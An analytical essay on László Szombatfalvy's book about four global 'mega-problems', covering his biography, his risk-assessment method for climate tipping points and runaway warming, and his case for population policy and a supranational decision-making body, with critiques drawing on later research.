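# László Szombatfalvy's "The Greatest Challenges of Our Time": its argument, influence and reception

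## The author, the book and the four problems it names

*The Greatest Challenges of Our Time* is a short book about global risk by László Szombatfalvy (1927–2022), a Hungarian-born investor who lived in Stockholm. He published it in Swedish in 2009 and in English in 2010. It covers four problems, which he calls mega-problems: environmental damage, climate change, political violence and poverty. He argues that politicians and the public underrate the risks because hardly anyone has tried to estimate them. He also argues that sovereign states, which answer to no higher authority, cannot deal with the problems through voluntary agreements. He proposes a supranational body whose decisions would bind states, including those that disagree.

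The main text has seven chapters. The first two introduce the problems, the third assesses their risks, the fourth looks for underlying causes, and the rest deal with remedies. Szombatfalvy kept the book short to reach as many readers as possible, and he advised readers without time for all of it to study a single diagram of causes and effects.

### An investor's book

László Szombatfalvy started a law degree in Budapest after the Second World War, according to *Laszlo Szombatfalvy, founder and history*, a brief biography from the Global Challenges Foundation, which he set up in 2012. He soon switched to art studies, then the least politically sensitive branch of education, and later became a professional illusionist. In 1956, the year of the Hungarian uprising against Soviet rule, he fled to Sweden. He arrived with nothing and performed magic in the refugee camps.

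In Sweden he went to business school and worked in the finance department of Shell's Swedish company. He began buying shares in the mid-1960s with 6,000 kronor and left Shell in 1971 to invest full time. By 1987, when he turned sixty and stopped actively managing his shares, he had an estimated fortune of 250 million kronor. Swedish investors knew him best for how he handled risk. He studied a company and its management closely, made optimistic and pessimistic long-range forecasts of its dividends, and looked for cheap, low-risk shares. The book takes the same approach to global risks.

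"I am not a scientist," Szombatfalvy writes in his foreword, adding that he has no deep knowledge of the separate fields the book covers. He hoped to contribute a way of structuring general knowledge and an approach centred on risk. The descriptive chapters are therefore a layman's summary of published material, such as the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (the UN's climate science body) and the *Stern Review*, a 2006 study of the economics of climate change. Some of the figures in these chapters are questionable, as discussed below.

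Szombatfalvy's concern was much older than the book. In another foreword, Anders Wijkman, a Swedish politician who had sat in the European Parliament and held a senior post at the United Nations, recalls a telephone call from him about thirty years earlier, when Wijkman was head of the Red Cross in Sweden. Szombatfalvy wanted to help pay for a feature film that would turn opinion against nuclear weapons and promote a new world order. It was to be a high-quality production for cinemas all over the world, and cost was no problem. He hoped Wijkman could persuade a director of Ingmar Bergman's stature to make it. Wijkman tried and failed, and the film was never made. He recalls that Leonid Brezhnev ruled the Soviet Union and Ronald Reagan was in the White House at the time of the call, which dates it to 1981 or 1982. If Wijkman, a friend, remembers this correctly, Szombatfalvy had already connected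 the book's two central ideas, a danger to all of humanity and a political order above the states, while he was still a full-time investor. Climate change became part of his concern later. Wijkman remembers Szombatfalvy approaching him again many years afterwards, and their long conversations about population, poverty, pollution and the climate.

### Editions and dates

Ekerlids, in Stockholm, published the Swedish original, *Vår tids största utmaningar*, in November 2009. Robert Skole's English translation and a revised Swedish edition followed in September 2010. An online library hosted by Stanford University lists the English book as Szombatfalvy (2010). The foundation now offers free downloads in Chinese, English, French, German, Spanish and Swedish, though the title on its Chinese entry translates as "Models of global governance in history", so that entry may be for a different publication.

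The foundation dates its English file of *The Greatest Challenges of Our Time* to 2009, but the file must be a revision later than both the Swedish original and the first English printing, most likely from 2011 or early 2012. The text mentions the failure of the Cancún climate summit, which took place in late 2010. A photograph caption names Dilma Rousseff as president of Brazil, an office she took up in January 2011, and Vladimir Putin as Russia's prime minister, a post he left in May 2012. Most of the country statistics still come from a database of August 2009.

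The English edition of Szombatfalvy's *The Greatest Challenges of Our Time* is also listed under two ISBNs. The publisher, Ekerlids, gives 978-91-7092-155-1 on its page for the book, while other references give 978-91-7092-157-5. Both have correct check digits, so a simple typing error is unlikely, and the second number may belong to another edition. The publisher's number is safer to use.

### Environmental damage

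Szombatfalvy defines environmental damage as human activity that affects the earth's ecological system so that, in the long run, humankind is "more harmed than helped". This definition is based on human welfare alone, so clearing a forest counts as damage only if people end up worse off.

Szombatfalvy divides environmental damage into direct and indirect. Direct damage comes from overusing renewable resources, as in overfishing or pumping too much groundwater, or from deliberate encroachment, such as draining wetlands. Indirect damage is a side effect that nobody intended and often nobody foresaw. He worries more about indirect damage because people cannot safely learn an ecosystem's limits by trial, as medicine does with treatments. There are many similar human beings, and a failed treatment does not endanger the species, but there is only one climate system, and testing how much it can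 bear would put it at risk.

His best illustration is the ozone layer, which shields life on land from ultraviolet radiation. Industrial chlorine compounds thinned it and opened a hole over the Antarctic before researchers found the cause and most countries banned the releases. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on the problem, told a Swedish magazine that it was "pure dumb luck" that industry had chosen chlorine from the beginning. If industry had used bromine, he said, the ozone layer would have disappeared worldwide.

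Szombatfalvy's main example of direct damage is deforestation. Forests once covered about 60 million square kilometres, or 40 percent of the earth's land. Humans had cleared about 10 million square kilometres by the mid-nineteenth century and have cleared another 10 million in the 150 years since. Szombatfalvy puts the loss of tropical rainforest at about 1 percent a year and attributes about 20 percent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions to deforestation. He also reports an estimate that about 40 percent of species have become extinct since the early 1970s. He gives no source for this estimate, which is far higher than any documented rate of extinction, but the case for treating deforestation as a serious problem does not depend on it.

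Szombatfalvy says the world as a whole has enough fresh water and food, but that both are very unevenly distributed. He doubts that agriculture can feed the larger population the UN forecasts for the middle of the century.

### Climate change

Climate change is a form of environmental damage by Szombatfalvy's definition, and he calls it a typical example of an indirect side effect. He counts only three mega-problems in the first chapter, but makes climate change a fourth in the second because it had been a political issue of the highest level for a decade. The separation therefore reflects the public debate rather than a difference in kind. This matters for the ranking because he describes environmental damage, including climate change, as potentially the greatest threat of all in the first chapter.

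Szombatfalvy describes the standard mechanism, in which greenhouse gases absorb heat radiating from the earth's surface and send part of it back. Without this effect, the average temperature would be about minus 19 degrees Celsius instead of about 14. Human emissions, mostly from fossil fuels, strengthen the effect. In 1896 the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius had already estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the earth by 5 to 6 degrees, although he expected the doubling to take thousands of years at the emission rates of his day.

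Szombatfalvy sorts the consequences into four groups of rising severity:

- General effects of higher temperatures, such as drought, storms, failed harvests and the spread of tropical species.
- Large-scale melting of ice. A sea-level rise of a metre or a few metres would be enough to make hundreds of millions of people homeless. The loss of mountain glaciers would also dry up rivers in the summer, and the glaciers of the Himalayas alone feed seven of Asia's largest.
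- Tipping points, thresholds past which part of the climate system changes greatly and, on human timescales, irreversibly. His examples include a collapse of the Gulf Stream and the drying of the Amazon rainforest into savannah.
- Runaway warming, in which thawing tundra and seabed sediments release so much methane that warming continues without further human emissions.

He calls the last of these humanity's "nightmare scenario Number One", and he tries to quantify its likelihood as part of his method of risk assessment.

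### Political violence

Under this heading he includes war, civil war, genocide, forced migration, terrorism and any other organised violence with a political objective. The present harm is large. Most of the dead and injured are civilians, wars in developing countries deepen poverty, and military budgets take up far more resources than aid to poor countries. He adds that conflicts also absorb political leaders' attention and so delay action on everything else.

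The greatest danger, however, is that a state or a terrorist group will use weapons of mass destruction. Szombatfalvy treats nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as part of the problem of political violence because he does not think anyone can remove them while the violence continues, though one passage of the first chapter names them in its place. In a world without nuclear weapons, the United States would be militarily superior to every other country, so any nuclear power that distrusts it has a reason to keep its arsenal. On this view, disarmament has to come with a peaceful way of settling disputes. A reader could accept the danger but doubt this diagnosis, since arms control might lower the risk without ending war.

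He cites two episodes as evidence that the danger is real. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, the United States blockaded Cuba to stop Soviet missiles and threatened massive retaliation for any launch. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five missiles on their way from the United States. The officer in charge, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would involve more than five missiles and did not pass on the alarm. Sunlight on clouds had caused the false alarm. Szombatfalvy adds that Petrov's superiors retired him early for breaking the rules. Two near misses are too few to estimate the probability of nuclear war, but they are evidence against the inference that deterrence is safe because it has not yet failed. Szombatfalvy is too reassuring about biological weapons. He writes that nobody has used them since the Second World War, but anthrax letters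 killed five people in the United States in 2001.

### Poverty

Szombatfalvy defines poverty as a lack of basic material resources that harms or endangers people's physical or mental health. This is stricter than defining it as having less than one's neighbours, and he points out that the accepted minimum in Sweden is far above the international poverty line. By his count, one in three people lives in unacceptable poverty.

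The clearest evidence is a table he drew from a database of the Swedish Institute of International Affairs. The table divides the world's people by the wealth of their countries.

| Group of nations | Share of world population | GNP per person, 2008 | Life expectancy | Literacy | Natural population growth per year | CO2 per person, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richest | 15% | $38,719 | 79 years | 99% | 0.36% | 12.4 tonnes |
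| Middle | 70% | $2,920 | 68 years | 81% | 1.14% | 3.0 tonnes |
| Poorest | 15% | $472 | 56 years | 58% | 2.26% | 0.4 tonnes |

Gross national product (GNP) per person is more than eighty times higher in the richest group than in the poorest, where it is about $1.30 a day. The ratio overstates the gap in what people can consume, because the figures appear to use market exchange rates and a dollar buys more in a poor country. The 23-year difference in life expectancy needs no such correction and is probably the most informative number in the table.

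Elsewhere in the chapter he writes that poverty kills one in five children before the age of five. That can only be true of the worst-off countries, since about 6 percent of children worldwide died before that age at the time, from all causes. Even at that rate, millions of young children died every year, many of them from hunger and dirty water.

### How the problems connect, and which is worst

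Szombatfalvy argues that no country can solve the four problems alone, that no satisfactory solution to any of them is in sight, and that all of them can harm both living people and later generations. In his account, they also make one another worse. Poor farmers clear forest, which adds carbon dioxide to the air and reduces rainfall. A warmer climate then cuts harvests and water supplies, first in the poorest countries. People fight over what is left or move elsewhere, and war makes the survivors even poorer. He concludes that each problem is difficult to correct independently of the others.

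The diagram at the end of the fourth chapter shows this web on two facing pages. Its background layer covers the broad developments of the past century, among them population growth, rapid technical progress, more resource-hungry ways of life and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Two other layers show the existing problems and the risks that go with them, from nuclear war and famine to new diseases and runaway warming. Szombatfalvy also lists what is missing, including a global population policy and a global system for settling conflicts, and labels the measures actually taken "totally insufficient". As a result, the problems remain or intensify and the risks grow. He attributes the missing measures to the excessive sovereignty of states and to poor public understanding, which are two of his three underlying causes. The third is population growth. The diagram summarises his argument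 but contains no measurements, so readers cannot judge from it how strong any of the links are.

Szombatfalvy ranks the problems both by future risk and by present suffering. Climate change comes first in future risk, and he considers it the greatest threat mankind has ever faced. Other environmental damage and political violence follow, although violence could cause a catastrophe sooner. Poverty comes last because it could do less damage than the others. The order changes completely when he ranks the problems by present suffering, because poverty now kills many more people than the other three combined.

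The two orderings are compatible, but they can lead to different decisions about where to spend money. Szombatfalvy doesn't say how to weigh a child who is dying this year against a small chance of disaster for everyone a century from now. He says that the price of ending poverty "can hardly be too high", and he speaks of sacrifices for the climate in nearly the same terms. His partial answer is that rich countries should pay poor ones enough for climate measures that the money also helps lift them out of poverty. Yet the last column of his table shows how hard it is to combine reducing poverty with lowering emissions. Across the three groups, emissions averaged about 4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person. If everyone had emitted as much as people in the richest countries, the total would have been roughly three times as large.

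Humans cause all four problems. The book mentions volcanic eruptions and meteor impacts only as causes of sudden ecological change before industrialisation, and new diseases only as a consequence of poverty, climate change or weapons. Szombatfalvy never mentions artificial intelligence. The technologies he fears are weapons and those that consume natural resources or pollute.

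## How the book measures risk and applies it to climate change

Szombatfalvy ranks the four mega-problems by future risk, using a method from his third chapter that he applies first to climate change. He defines a risk as a harmful event that may happen, with a known or unknown probability. Its size depends on how much damage is possible and how likely that damage is. For ordinary economic losses, he multiplies the two. In round numbers, a house that would cost $300,000 to rebuild and has a one-in-1,000 chance of burning down each year carries a risk of $300 a year. This is also the theoretical insurance premium, before the insurer adds its costs and profit.

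### Losses that money cannot repair

The chapter's central claim is that this formula fails for irreplaceable losses, such as death or a permanently reduced quality of life. Szombatfalvy argues that in these cases the size of the possible damage matters more than its probability, and that the probability becomes insignificant if the damage is extreme. He compares this to multiplying infinity by a small number, which still gives infinity.

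Szombatfalvy's example is a couple whose young daughter has a rare illness that may kill her. A treatment abroad would cure her, but they have no savings, so they borrow the money and live much more cheaply for five years to pay it back. He thinks hardly anyone would expect their willingness to make sacrifices to shrink in proportion if the chance of death were only a sixth as large, or a thirtieth. He also believes they would take the same loan for a treatment that lowered the danger without removing it.

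Both judgments are plausible, but neither requires an infinite loss. Suppose the parents value their daughter's life at V, the loan costs them L, and the treatment lowers her chance of dying by p. Under the ordinary formula, they should borrow whenever p × V is greater than L. If they would still borrow when p is a thirtieth as large, V must be at least thirty times the minimum implied by the first case. The example shows only that the loss is enormous compared with the loan. An infinite V would undermine the second judgment, because half of an infinite risk is still infinite, so a treatment that halved the danger would appear to achieve nothing. Szombatfalvy says it would be "completely wrong" to see no point in lowering a large climate risk.

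A better reason to distrust the insurance formula is that it depends on spreading losses across many cases. Hanger-Kopp and Handmer point out in *The need for a new narrative* that the modern concept of risk grew out of the sharing of commercial losses and that people now apply it at any scale. An insurer can rely on averages because it covers thousands of houses and only a few burn, but humanity has one climate and nobody to share the loss with. This is a reason to give the worst outcomes extra, though not infinite, weight. The French crisis researcher Patrick Lagadec went further in a 2003 interview with La Recherche, warning against treating quantitative reasoning as a central dogma when ignorance is vast or the possible severity extreme. His warning also applies to the percentages that Szombatfalvy calculates later in the chapter.

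### Negligible probability and the rule above it

Nobody can avoid every small chance of disaster and still lead a normal life. Szombatfalvy therefore calls a probability negligible if people generally act as though it were zero, even when the possible damage is very large. To find the upper limit of negligible probability, he looks at travel. In the period he examined, there was about one crash per million flights. He argues that passenger aviation would not survive a rate of one in a thousand, and he doubts that people would have accepted more than ten times the actual rate. After a similar estimate for car trips in Sweden, he concludes that the limit is close to these accident rates, at least for events that kill between one and several hundred people.

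Szombatfalvy admits that this is not a scientific result and that the crash rate may owe more to reliable technology than to public tolerance. Later figures support that doubt. IEEE Spectrum's *Keep On Flying* gives a rate of one fatal accident per 2.38 million flights for 2014, the best on record at the time, but passengers' tolerance of danger had not halved in the meantime.

If a danger is below the limit, in Szombatfalvy's words, "that's the end of our worries". If it is above the limit, any sacrifice smaller than the potential damage is reasonable. Under this rule, a family should spend nothing on a danger just under the limit but could reasonably spend almost everything it has on one just over it, although the two dangers are practically the same.

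The rule also can't be used to choose between two irreplaceable goods when there is only enough money to protect one. If the parents had two sick children and could borrow enough to treat only one, either loan would be reasonable under the rule. They could use the plain formula to choose the treatment that prevents more expected harm.

In a safety-law judgment quoted by the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, the court weighs the risk itself, not just the possible harm, against the money, time and trouble of avoiding it. The defendants are not liable if the risk is insignificant compared with that sacrifice. The agency's text adds that this comparison is harder when people may die, because someone has to put a figure on human life. Szombatfalvy is right about that difficulty, but his rule avoids it only by ignoring how likely the deaths are.

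His comparison with travel has another flaw. Szombatfalvy concludes that climate catastrophe, even on an optimistic estimate, is a thousand times more probable than a car accident, but his accident rates are per trip, while his climate probabilities cover roughly two centuries. The International Federation of Airworthiness notes that aviation statistics are given per flight, per departure or per hour, and that time of exposure relates best to people's lives. An American's chance of dying in a car crash, for example, is 1 in 9,395 in a year but 1 in 120 over a lifetime, according to *Don't Worry About Car Crashes, You're Just Going to Die* (Geier, 2016). Over two hundred years, the yearly rate would add up to about 2 percent. Most of the thousandfold difference therefore disappears over equal periods, and the case for treating the climate as the graver danger has to rest mainly on the size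 of the damage.

### Tiny chances of vast losses

Relying on the size of the damage creates a problem. In the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger threatens an astronomically large harm unless the victim hands over some money. Even if the victim is almost sure the threat is empty, the stranger can name a harm large enough that anyone who simply multiplies damage by probability has to pay. If the threatened loss were infinite, any probability above zero would be enough. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) is one of several works in decision theory that treat this as a reason to look for another rule. It also cites an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that the number of possible future lives is so large that an almost unimaginably small reduction in the risk of extinction is worth more than a billion lives today. It notes that even committed utilitarians may find this troubling.

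Philosophers call a method fanatical when small probabilities can determine its answers in this way. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) deals with confidence in moral theories rather than the likelihood of events, but its way of grading fanaticism applies to both. A method is fanatical at level k if something with probability k can determine the decision, and "Pascalian" if that holds for every k, however small. Szombatfalvy's infinity argument is Pascalian when taken alone. His concept of negligible probability excludes risks below roughly the accident rate of a flight, which contradicts the argument, since an infinite loss multiplied by one in ten million is still infinite. Because he needs this limit, he has to stop treating the loss as infinite.

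The best reply on Szombatfalvy's behalf is that the probabilities of climate catastrophe are neither invented nor tiny, unlike those in Pascal's mugging. The Institute for Futures Studies' *The climate debate underestimates the risk of catastrophic outcomes* reports that the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius argued along these lines at a symposium in Lund in 2026. He said that good climate decisions must also take account of unlikely events if their consequences could be extreme. One can accept this without giving in to the mugger. *Exceeding Expectations* proposes that a choice is required only if it offers at least as good a chance as the alternatives of reaching every level of outcome, and a better chance of reaching some. Given enough background uncertainty, this rule agrees in most cases with multiplying probabilities by consequences, but it does not force anyone to act on minute probabilities.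 The reply therefore depends on how likely the climate events are.

### The survey of 43 experts

Szombatfalvy's main evidence is a survey by Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009), in *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*. They asked climate scientists about five large changes under three ranges of warming up to the year 2200. He turned their bar charts into averages:

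| Event | Warming below 2.7°C | 2.7–4.7°C | 4.7–8.7°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf Stream slows by at least 80% | 6% | 17% | 34% |
| Greenland's ice melts almost entirely | 20% | 43% | 67% |
| West Antarctic ice sheet disintegrates | 18% | 29% | 49% |
| At least half the Amazon rainforest dies | 17% | 31% | 45% |
| El Niño becomes more common and stronger | 8% | 19% | 31% |

Neither the book nor the survey combines the averages in the first column. Based on those averages, the chance of at least one event is between 20 percent, the chance of the most likely event, and 69 percent, the sum of all five. If the events were independent, it would be 1 − (0.94 × 0.80 × 0.82 × 0.83 × 0.92), or about 53 percent. But they are not independent. Most respondents saw some effect of one event on another in 12 of the 20 possible pairings, and in 7 of these the first event made the second more likely. Kriegler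 and colleagues took these interactions into account, gave each leading expert equal weight, and calculated a range of 10 to 86 percent for the lowest band of warming.

Szombatfalvy overstates the result when he writes that the scientists thought several of these changes would most probably occur even in the lowest band. By his own averages, the chance of two or more changes is at most about 35 percent, however they are connected, and about 14 percent if they are independent.

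He also describes the events as occurring before 2200, whereas the experts judged whether warming would trigger them by then, meaning start them or make them inevitable. One respondent thought Greenland's ice would take at least 600 years to melt.

He also lowers the averages by counting between 7 and 29 percent of the experts on each event as zeros, on the grounds that they thought it would not happen or would not be dangerous. Some of them had only declined to give a probability. The only expert counted as zero for West Antarctica was unsure about the timescale. For the Amazon, 10 of 14 experts gave figures, and leaving out the other four would raise the average from 17 to about 24 percent.

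The survey is rough evidence. Kriegler and colleagues collected the answers in 2005 and 2006 from volunteers, who may have been more worried than their peers. A third of the estimates spanned at least half of the scale from zero to one, and 71 percent of those for the lowest warming had a lower bound of zero. Still, the survey is enough to support Szombatfalvy's main point, because even the most cautious way of combining the estimates gave at least a 16 percent chance of triggering one of the events at medium warming and 56 percent at high warming. Kriegler and colleagues concluded that the answers did not support the idea of "high consequence, low probability events".

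His answer to sceptics is weaker. He argues that even someone who gives the experts a one percent chance of being right should find the risk far above the level people accept in traffic. But for Greenland, that assumption would reduce the risk to 0.2 percent over two centuries, below the 2 percent a driver faces over the same period.

The danger to the ice sheets now looks greater than it did in the survey, although the melting would take many centuries. David Armstrong McKay and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Science* in 2022 and put the most likely thresholds for both ice sheets at about 1.5 degrees above pre-industrial temperatures, which the world has almost reached. Their central estimates were higher for the Amazon, at about 3.5 degrees, and for the Atlantic current system that includes the Gulf Stream, at about 4 degrees, both with wide ranges. They did not list El Niño as a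 tipping point.

### The estimate of runaway warming

Szombatfalvy had no survey to use for runaway warming, his worst case. He writes that most researchers avoided saying in public how much warming would set it off. He relies on one who did, Sergej Zimov, the head of a research station in Siberia. Zimov told the Swedish newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* that warming of more than five degrees would inevitably thaw all the permafrost, and that there was a risk of reaching "the critical point" at two degrees.

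Szombatfalvy's calculation combines a table of long-term warming at different concentrations of greenhouse gases with a guess about the threshold for runaway warming. The table gives concentrations in parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide or its equivalent in other gases. For 450 ppm, which he treats as the present level, the Hadley Centre in Britain gave 1.7 to 3.7 degrees, a synthesis of eleven studies 0.8 to 6.4, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) 1.4 to 3.1, with 2.1 most likely. For the threshold, he assumes that Zimov is far too pessimistic, and he spreads the possible values along a bell curve. This gives him one probability of runaway warming for each source. The three results differ, but he says that none would be negligible even at a hundredth of its size.

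The result depends heavily on the bell curve, for which Szombatfalvy cites no research. Most of the Hadley Centre's range for 450 ppm would lead to disaster if the threshold were two degrees, but none of it would if the threshold were five.

Zimov's concern about permafrost was reasonable. Permafrost stores nearly twice as much carbon as the atmosphere, according to the World Economic Forum's *A Decade Left*. Chris Burn, a Canadian permafrost expert quoted in Grist's *If you're not worried about melting permafrost, you should be* (2009), said that losing just 1 percent of that carbon would come close to a year of industrial emissions. The Arctic is also warming at twice the global rate, according to Treffeisen and Grosfeld's *Klimawandel in Sibirien* (2021). But Zimov was at the pessimistic end of his field. The World Economic Forum's *Arctic's melting permafrost will cost nearly $70 trillion,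 study finds* (2019) describes him as expecting the thaw to speed up warming beyond even some of the most pessimistic forecasts.

Later estimates make both parts of the calculation less alarming. The book's row for 550 ppm of carbon dioxide, almost double the pre-industrial 280, has a range of 1.2 to 9.1 degrees from the eleven studies. The IPCC's 2021 assessment put climate sensitivity, the long-term warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, at about 3 degrees, very likely between 2 and 5. The best estimate has hardly changed since the book, but the extreme values have lost most of their support. Warming at a concentration C is roughly the sensitivity multiplied by log₂(C/280), so 450 ppm would very likely bring between 1.4 and 3.4 degrees.

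The same assessment can be used to test whether warming could run away. For warming to sustain itself, each degree would have to release enough gas to cause at least one more degree. The IPCC estimated that each degree releases about 18 billion tonnes of carbon from permafrost as carbon dioxide by 2100, with a range of 3 to 41 billion. A thousand billion tonnes of carbon warm the planet by about 1.65 degrees, so 18 billion add about 0.03 degrees. Methane from permafrost increases that by about a sixth. The models represent sudden thaw poorly, and the release will continue after 2100, but the estimate would have to be about thirty times too low for warming to run away. The IPCC also thought it very unlikely that methane frozen in the seabed would noticeably change the course of warming this century.

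Thawing permafrost therefore makes it harder to stop warming at any given level, but runaway warming is now a remote possibility. Szombatfalvy's argument about runaway warming, unlike his argument about the ice sheets, begins to depend on a tiny chance of a vast loss.

### What happens when emissions stop

Szombatfalvy also concludes from the table of concentrations that today's greenhouse gases will eventually cause dangerous warming "even if we could succeed in halting further emissions", because the climate system reacts slowly. He puts the possibility of lowering the probability of serious climate catastrophes at zero, in both the short and the long term.

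This confuses two situations. The table gives the warming that follows if the concentration stays constant, which would require continued emissions. If people stopped emitting carbon dioxide altogether, the oceans and plants would keep absorbing some of what is already in the air, and the concentration would fall. The weaker greenhouse effect would roughly cancel the delayed warming of the oceans. The IPCC concluded in 2021 that temperatures would probably change by less than 0.3 degrees in either direction in the decades after carbon dioxide emissions reached zero. Other pollutants complicate this, because sulphate particles, which cool the planet, would disappear within weeks, while methane would take about a decade.

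Szombatfalvy is right that stopping emissions would not undo the damage. Temperatures would stay high for centuries, and ice sheets would keep melting and the sea rising. Carbon dioxide has also continued to increase, reaching about 425 ppm in 2024, not counting other greenhouse gases. But further warming depends mostly on future emissions, so people can still lower the probability of passing the higher thresholds. This strengthens his case for cutting emissions quickly.

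### The two-degree target

When Szombatfalvy wrote, leading politicians had agreed to aim for no more than two degrees of warming. He calls this "a simple but dangerous answer" and gives four objections:

- Nobody knows how much warming leads to catastrophe.
- Nobody knows which concentration of greenhouse gases leads to a given amount of warming.
- Nobody knows how much emission leads to a given concentration.
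- A fixed limit lulls the public into believing that everything below it is safe.

He would rather minimise the risk by cutting emissions as much as possible, on condition that this does not sacrifice people's other interests.

His first objection is really an argument for a lower limit. The next two are much weaker now, because researchers found, around the time the book appeared, that warming rises almost in proportion to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted. They can therefore convert a temperature into a quantity of emissions without first estimating a concentration. Limiting temperature also makes sense because many changes, from heat extremes to the loss of permafrost, grow in direct relation to warming, according to the IPCC, as quoted in Daily Maverick's *Global Risks Report 2022*.

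A numerical target is also useful in negotiations. Governments can compare their combined pledges with a two-degree limit, whereas any government could claim to meet a goal of cutting emissions as far as its other interests allow.

The objection about false security has held up better. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025) writes that every additional 0.1 degrees makes temperature extremes more frequent and intense, so two degrees does not separate safe warming from dangerous warming. Governments partly accepted this in the Paris Agreement of 2015, when they promised to keep warming well below two degrees and to try to limit it to 1.5.

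A climate target can also include the probability of missing it, which is close to what Szombatfalvy wanted from scientists. In 2021 the IPCC estimated that people could emit another 1,150 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the start of 2020 and have a two-in-three chance of keeping warming below two degrees. For a five-in-six chance, the limit was 900 billion tonnes. Even the lower limit leaves a one-in-six chance of exceeding two degrees, far above any risk he would call negligible.

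## Population, sovereignty and the case for a global decision-making body

Szombatfalvy traces the four mega-problems to three underlying causes: population growth, excessive state sovereignty, and poor understanding among the public and politicians. He calls these causes invisible because political leaders rarely discuss them. They also reinforce one another. For example, a government can treat a high birth rate as an internal affair, and voters who underrate global dangers have no reason to want their state to give up power.

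### Population growth

A larger population needs more energy, food and farmland, so it clears more forest and emits more greenhouse gases. It also has less water and fish per person, and Szombatfalvy cites the Rwandan genocide as an example of the violence that can follow. A farm that supports one family cannot support the families of all the children who inherit it. Poverty in turn keeps birth rates high, because poor people have little schooling or access to family planning and many women become pregnant against their will.

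He adds that shortages can grow much faster than populations. Suppose 100 people need 100 units of water and have 90. If 10 more people arrive, the shortage rises from 10 units to 20, so a 10 percent increase in population doubles the shortage.

That reasoning holds where supply is fixed, but his claim that population growth is a main cause of climate change is weaker. In his table of rich and poor countries, the poorest 15 percent of humanity had the fastest population growth but produced only about 1.5 percent of carbon dioxide emissions. If emissions per person had stayed constant in each group, population growth would have raised the world total by about 0.8 percent a year. Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff (2020), in *The Challenges of the 21st Century*, put the actual growth of fossil-fuel emissions since 1990 at 2 percent a year. Most of the increase therefore came from higher emissions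 per person.

Szombatfalvy also thinks the world can hardly solve poverty before it halts population growth in the poorest countries. Yet the number of people in extreme poverty fell by more than a billion between 1990 and 2015, while the world gained about two billion people. Sub-Saharan Africa fits his account better, since the share of people who were poor fell there but their number rose.

Szombatfalvy's forecast for the middle of the century has held up. The book's population chart gives a UN projection of 9 to 10 billion people in about 2050, and the UN now expects about 9.7 billion. He also warns that the population would double in two generations if it kept growing at the rate of his day, but such a doubling now looks very unlikely. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), still the newest edition, gives an 80 percent probability that the population will peak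 this century, up from about 30 percent a decade earlier. The UN expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to IISD's *Global population to peak this century*. Women now have 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 in 1990.

Some researchers expect an even earlier peak. A Chinese news report, 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), describes a model by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a co-author in which world population peaks at 9 billion in 2056. But the United Nations expects the populations of nine countries, including Angola, Niger and Somalia, to double between 2024 and 2054.

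### The right to decide family size

Szombatfalvy wants the public to accept that no woman has a human right to a third child. This contradicts several UN texts. In 1968 a UN conference in Tehran proclaimed that parents have a basic right to decide freely and responsibly how many children to have and when. The 1979 convention on discrimination against women legally bound the states that joined it to give women the same right as men to make this decision. The word "responsibly" allows appeals to parents to consider other people, but a right to decide freely rules out a limit of two children.

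His own programme does not need such a limit. He proposes education, better health care, jobs for women and family planning, all of which help people have the number of children they want. Denying the right would matter only if a government meant to use compulsion. In China, the one country he credits with serious action, officials forced women to have abortions and sterilisations under the one-child policy, which began around 1980. Fertility there had already fallen from nearly six children per woman to fewer than three during the 1970s, under an earlier campaign that also used pressure. China's population is now shrinking, and its government encourages births. The proposal is therefore dangerous and unnecessary, and the book would be stronger without it.

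### Poor understanding

Szombatfalvy blames the public's poor understanding of the worst risks on gaps in knowledge, wishful thinking, and experts and politicians who play those risks down. For example, nobody has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, and he thinks this has given people a false sense of security. He considers public understanding decisive because he believes voters will let their leaders limit sovereignty only if they see the danger.

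Global emissions have kept rising even though concern about the climate is now widespread. Peter Andre and colleagues reported in *Nature Climate Change* in 2024 that, in a survey of 125 countries, 89 percent of people wanted their governments to do more about climate change and 69 percent said they would give up 1 percent of their income to fight it.

A well-informed country can still gain by leaving the effort to others. Walker, Barrett and colleagues (2009), in *Looming global-scale failures and missing institutions*, describe this as the core of the problem, because all nations gain if all cooperate but each is tempted to free-ride. A state uses its sovereign power to overcome this temptation among its own citizens, but nobody has comparable power over states. This supports Szombatfalvy's view of sovereignty, but it also means better public understanding would achieve less than he hopes.

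### The argument for a supranational body

He finds three faults in voluntary agreements between states. Negotiations drag on while the problems get worse, national interests dominate the results, and states can break their promises because there are no sanctions. His case for a supranational body has four steps:

1. Only global action can solve global problems.
2. Global action requires global decisions.
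3. Only a supranational body can make global decisions.
4. No effective supranational body exists.

Szombatfalvy's argument implies that nobody can solve global problems until a supranational decision-making body exists. The argument is weakest where it claims that only such a body can make global decisions. States can also make them by treaty, and the book itself contains the best example.

### The ozone layer

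Szombatfalvy reports that most countries passed laws against the chlorine compounds that were destroying the ozone layer. He does not mention that they did so under a treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which every state has since ratified. The UN's weather agency, the WMO, says in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* that the protocol is widely regarded as the most successful environmental treaty ever.

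The ozone layer is recovering. WMO (2026) reports that the Antarctic ozone hole of 2025 was one of the least severe in over two decades. The ozone deficit peaked at 36.7 million tonnes, compared with an average of 50.1 million in 1990–2010. Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025) reports that American government scientists credit the treaty's controls. Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day* reports that, if current policies continue, the layer should return to its 1980 state by 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

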